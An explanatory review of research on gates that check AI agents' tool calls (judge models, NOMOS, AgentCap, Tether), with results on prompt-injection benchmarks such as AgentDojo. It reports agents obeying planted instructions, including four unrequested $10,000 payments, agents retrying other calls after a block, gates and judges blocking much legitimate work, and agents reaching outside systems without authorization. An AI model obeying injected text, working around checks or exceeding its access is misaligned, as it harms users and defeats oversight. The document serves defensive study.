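Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate requests and 35 malicious ones. Each threshold was set using half the data, which contained only 17 or 18 violations, so with a 5% target for missed violations, every judge blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. The judges saw short instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a judge with more context could do better.

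Small error rates add up over many calls, as they did over the room's 288 daily steps. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of missing each forbidden call, an agent that attempts 20 has about an 18% chance of getting at least one through. To keep the risk over 20 calls below 5%, Ray's simplest method divides the target by 20, and the resulting target of 0.25% per call requires at least 399 examples of violations. Setting the threshold from whole recorded episodes avoids the division.

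The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the examples. In one of Ray's tests, one short change to the text the judges read raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, even though the requested action stayed the same.

A judge's ability to use the context depends on the model. Ray showed the judges each of 123 tool calls twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from material the agent had read. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the second, unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 cases. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 cases and gave both versions equal scores in the rest.

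### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent that receives an error may try something else, so a gate affects which calls it later evaluates. Ray illustrates this with a small invented model. The agent's first call gets a high risk score 40% of the time, and 80% of those calls are forbidden. The other first calls get a low score, and 20% of them are forbidden. If the gate blocks the first call, the agent makes a second one, which always gets a low score. This second call is forbidden 60% of the time after a blocked high-scoring call and 2% of the time after a blocked low-scoring one.

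Without a gate, a forbidden call goes through with probability 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.44. Someone who looked only at first calls would expect a gate that blocks high scores to reduce this to 0.12. Because of the second attempts, the real figure is

0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.36

To reach 0.12, the gate has to record that it blocked a high-scoring call and block the second attempt as well. This triples the average number of permitted calls it blocks, from 0.08 to 0.24 per episode.

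Engineers could not learn any of this from logs of an agent without a gate, because those logs contain no second attempts. Ray proves that such logs, even with the judge's error rates, are not enough in general to determine the best trade-off a gate can achieve, so engineers have to run the agent again with the gate in place.

Ray did so with a small agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark where some of the material an agent reads contains planted instructions. Each condition had 949 episodes.

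| Gate | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Calls affected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25.4% | – |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 18.0% | 78% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 24.3% | 12% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge's reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as proof that blocking led the agent to take different actions, though ordinary variation between runs might explain some of them.

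### Gates that raised task success

Blocking can also help an agent finish its work. In the simulated airline, Reddy and colleagues placed four short programs between the agent and the booking system. Each program encoded one rule, such as the conditions for cancelling a booking, and checked proposed changes against the database. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each.

Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). Repeating the experiment with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%. A forbidden cancellation leaves the final database incorrect, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly.

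The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

An audit of the individual gates found large differences that a total for the whole set would have hidden. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The gate for baggage charges blocked 42 calls, only two of which were violations. The audit also covered a fifth candidate. Removing any gate except the one for cancellations raised the success rate.

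Reddy and colleagues also tested a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden requests. Adding gates there reduced successful runs from 40 of 64 to 37, largely because of a coding error in one gate. Even in the airline tests, the agent did not always recover after a gate blocked it. On one task it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

The airline result has limits. The researchers wrote the gates from the rulebook and tested them on a single set of tasks. The error messages may have helped the agent as much as the blocks did. The gates also let a call through if the gate program crashes.

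### Turning a rulebook into a gate

Writing gates by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates it. The program splits a rulebook into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause by choosing from a fixed list of conditions. The model does this five times, and the program keeps rules by majority vote. The finished gate runs without a language model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot unlock a payment by claiming that the user approved it.

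Before the proposed rules reach the gate, a conventional program checks for any that cannot work. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have started. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 13% of 53 for the shop. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

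A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed old conversations to see what a new gate would have blocked. In a simulated phone company, one rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs, because it reversed a clause that told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment.

The study measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because the compiled rules would have counted every action they allowed as compliant. The table shows the share of executed database changes that broke the hand-written rules.

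| Simulation | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, which could by itself reduce violations. However, the share of airline runs that completed the task without a violation also rose, from 32.4% to 47.6%. In the shop, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but the gain nearly disappears if the confirmation rule is read to let one confirmation from the customer cover several announced changes. Under that reading, the violation rate without the gate is also much lower, at 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop.

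A language model asked to review 160 of the changes agreed with the hand-written rules on only about half of them. Yu and colleagues checked the 77 disagreements against the records. They attributed 43 to different readings of the rulebook, so much of the uncertainty is about what the rulebook means. They attributed another 30 to errors by the model and 3 to errors in their own rules, which they then corrected. They could not resolve the last one.

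### Gates against planted instructions

The banking part of AgentDojo resembles the payment example. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes rules for each task from the user's request.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

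The agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 attacked runs with the NOMOS gate, and the gate blocked it every time. The absence of successful attacks was therefore not just due to the agent ignoring the planted instructions. Most of Progent's failures came from requests that do not name an account, such as "pay the bill, like last month", so rules written from the request could not tell the right account from the wrong one. The NOMOS rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, so it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee.

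AgentDojo has no rulebook, so Yu and colleagues wrote one with knowledge of the benchmark. The gate's effect on ordinary tasks also varied widely between parts of the benchmark. In the part built around the messaging service Slack, broadening one rule reduced the attacks that the agent carried out from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks require the agent to act on names it has found by reading.

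*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces an agent's standing permissions with short-lived tokens. The agent has to request a token for each call and state a purpose. A program outside the model checks the request against the rules, including where important arguments came from. It blocks a payment if the recipient's account appears only in untrusted material. An approved token specifies the action and the resource, and a second program verifies it before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. These rules don't limit the total amount that many tokens could move in a day, so the $100 cap would still need a running total.

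The system also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each anomaly, including a blocked request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of its distance from 1. The example rules require a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. With these settings, one false block would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay again.

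Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 949 attacked tasks and on 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent. It reduced the number of successful attacks with both models they tried, and no attack succeeded with GPT-5.4. The 949 attacks reuse the same 97 user tasks, so they aren't independent. If they were, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.3%. Each result also comes from a single run, and an attacker who studied the rules might find other attacks. The guarantee depends on people labelling the right sources as trusted.

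### Watching what a command does

Agents that write software can often run any command, and a command's name may reveal little about its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes, and checks these effects against the rules. If the rules permit them, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

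Tether also labels files and carries the labels along when the agent copies the files. An agent may upload a public status report, but Tether blocks the same command if the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report. Because Tether cannot always determine what a program did with the data it read, it treats any file the program writes as containing information from the files it read earlier. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a flow between files that Tether tracks.

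Sistla and colleagues tested one set of rules on two benchmarks for coding agents, changing only the labels for each task.

| Benchmark | Runs with an attack | Ordinary runs | Attacks blocked, in scope | Ordinary runs blocked, in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages cover only runs whose actions Tether can model, so the 100% does not apply to all 344 attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a team that ran 20 such sessions a day would have about one wrongly blocked. Tether can also prove properties of its rules, for example that they never allow network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. These proofs assume that Tether has correctly worked out what each command did.

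### What still gets through

A compiled rule can be weaker than the clause it came from. In the shop, the NOMOS gate let through 40 violations. Fourteen were of the clause that requires the customer's confirmation, and they passed mostly because the compiled rule did not cover the tool for changing an address. The other 26 were of clauses for which the gate had no rule. A compiled rule can also be too strict. The airline gate blocked cabin upgrades on basic-economy bookings, which the rulebook allows. An auditor can find both kinds of error by comparing each clause with its rule and the list of tools the rule covers.

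A gate also allows harmful actions that its rules don't forbid. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, the agent followed planted instructions but sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rules permitted. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one task where the user had only asked a question, the agent made four payments of $10,000. The rules set no cap on payments, and a daily cap of $10,000 would have stopped the last three.

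The gate cannot detect some of an agent's effects. Tether cannot follow data in detail through a database or a program that was already running in the background, although it can block access to them altogether. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, one attack only required the agent to give the user a misleading answer, so there was no tool call to check. Any gate also fails if the agent can bypass it, so Palumbo and colleagues make complete coverage a condition of their guarantee. In 2026, agents under test or in training at several laboratories reached outside systems without authorization, which shows only that stating a limit is different from enforcing it.
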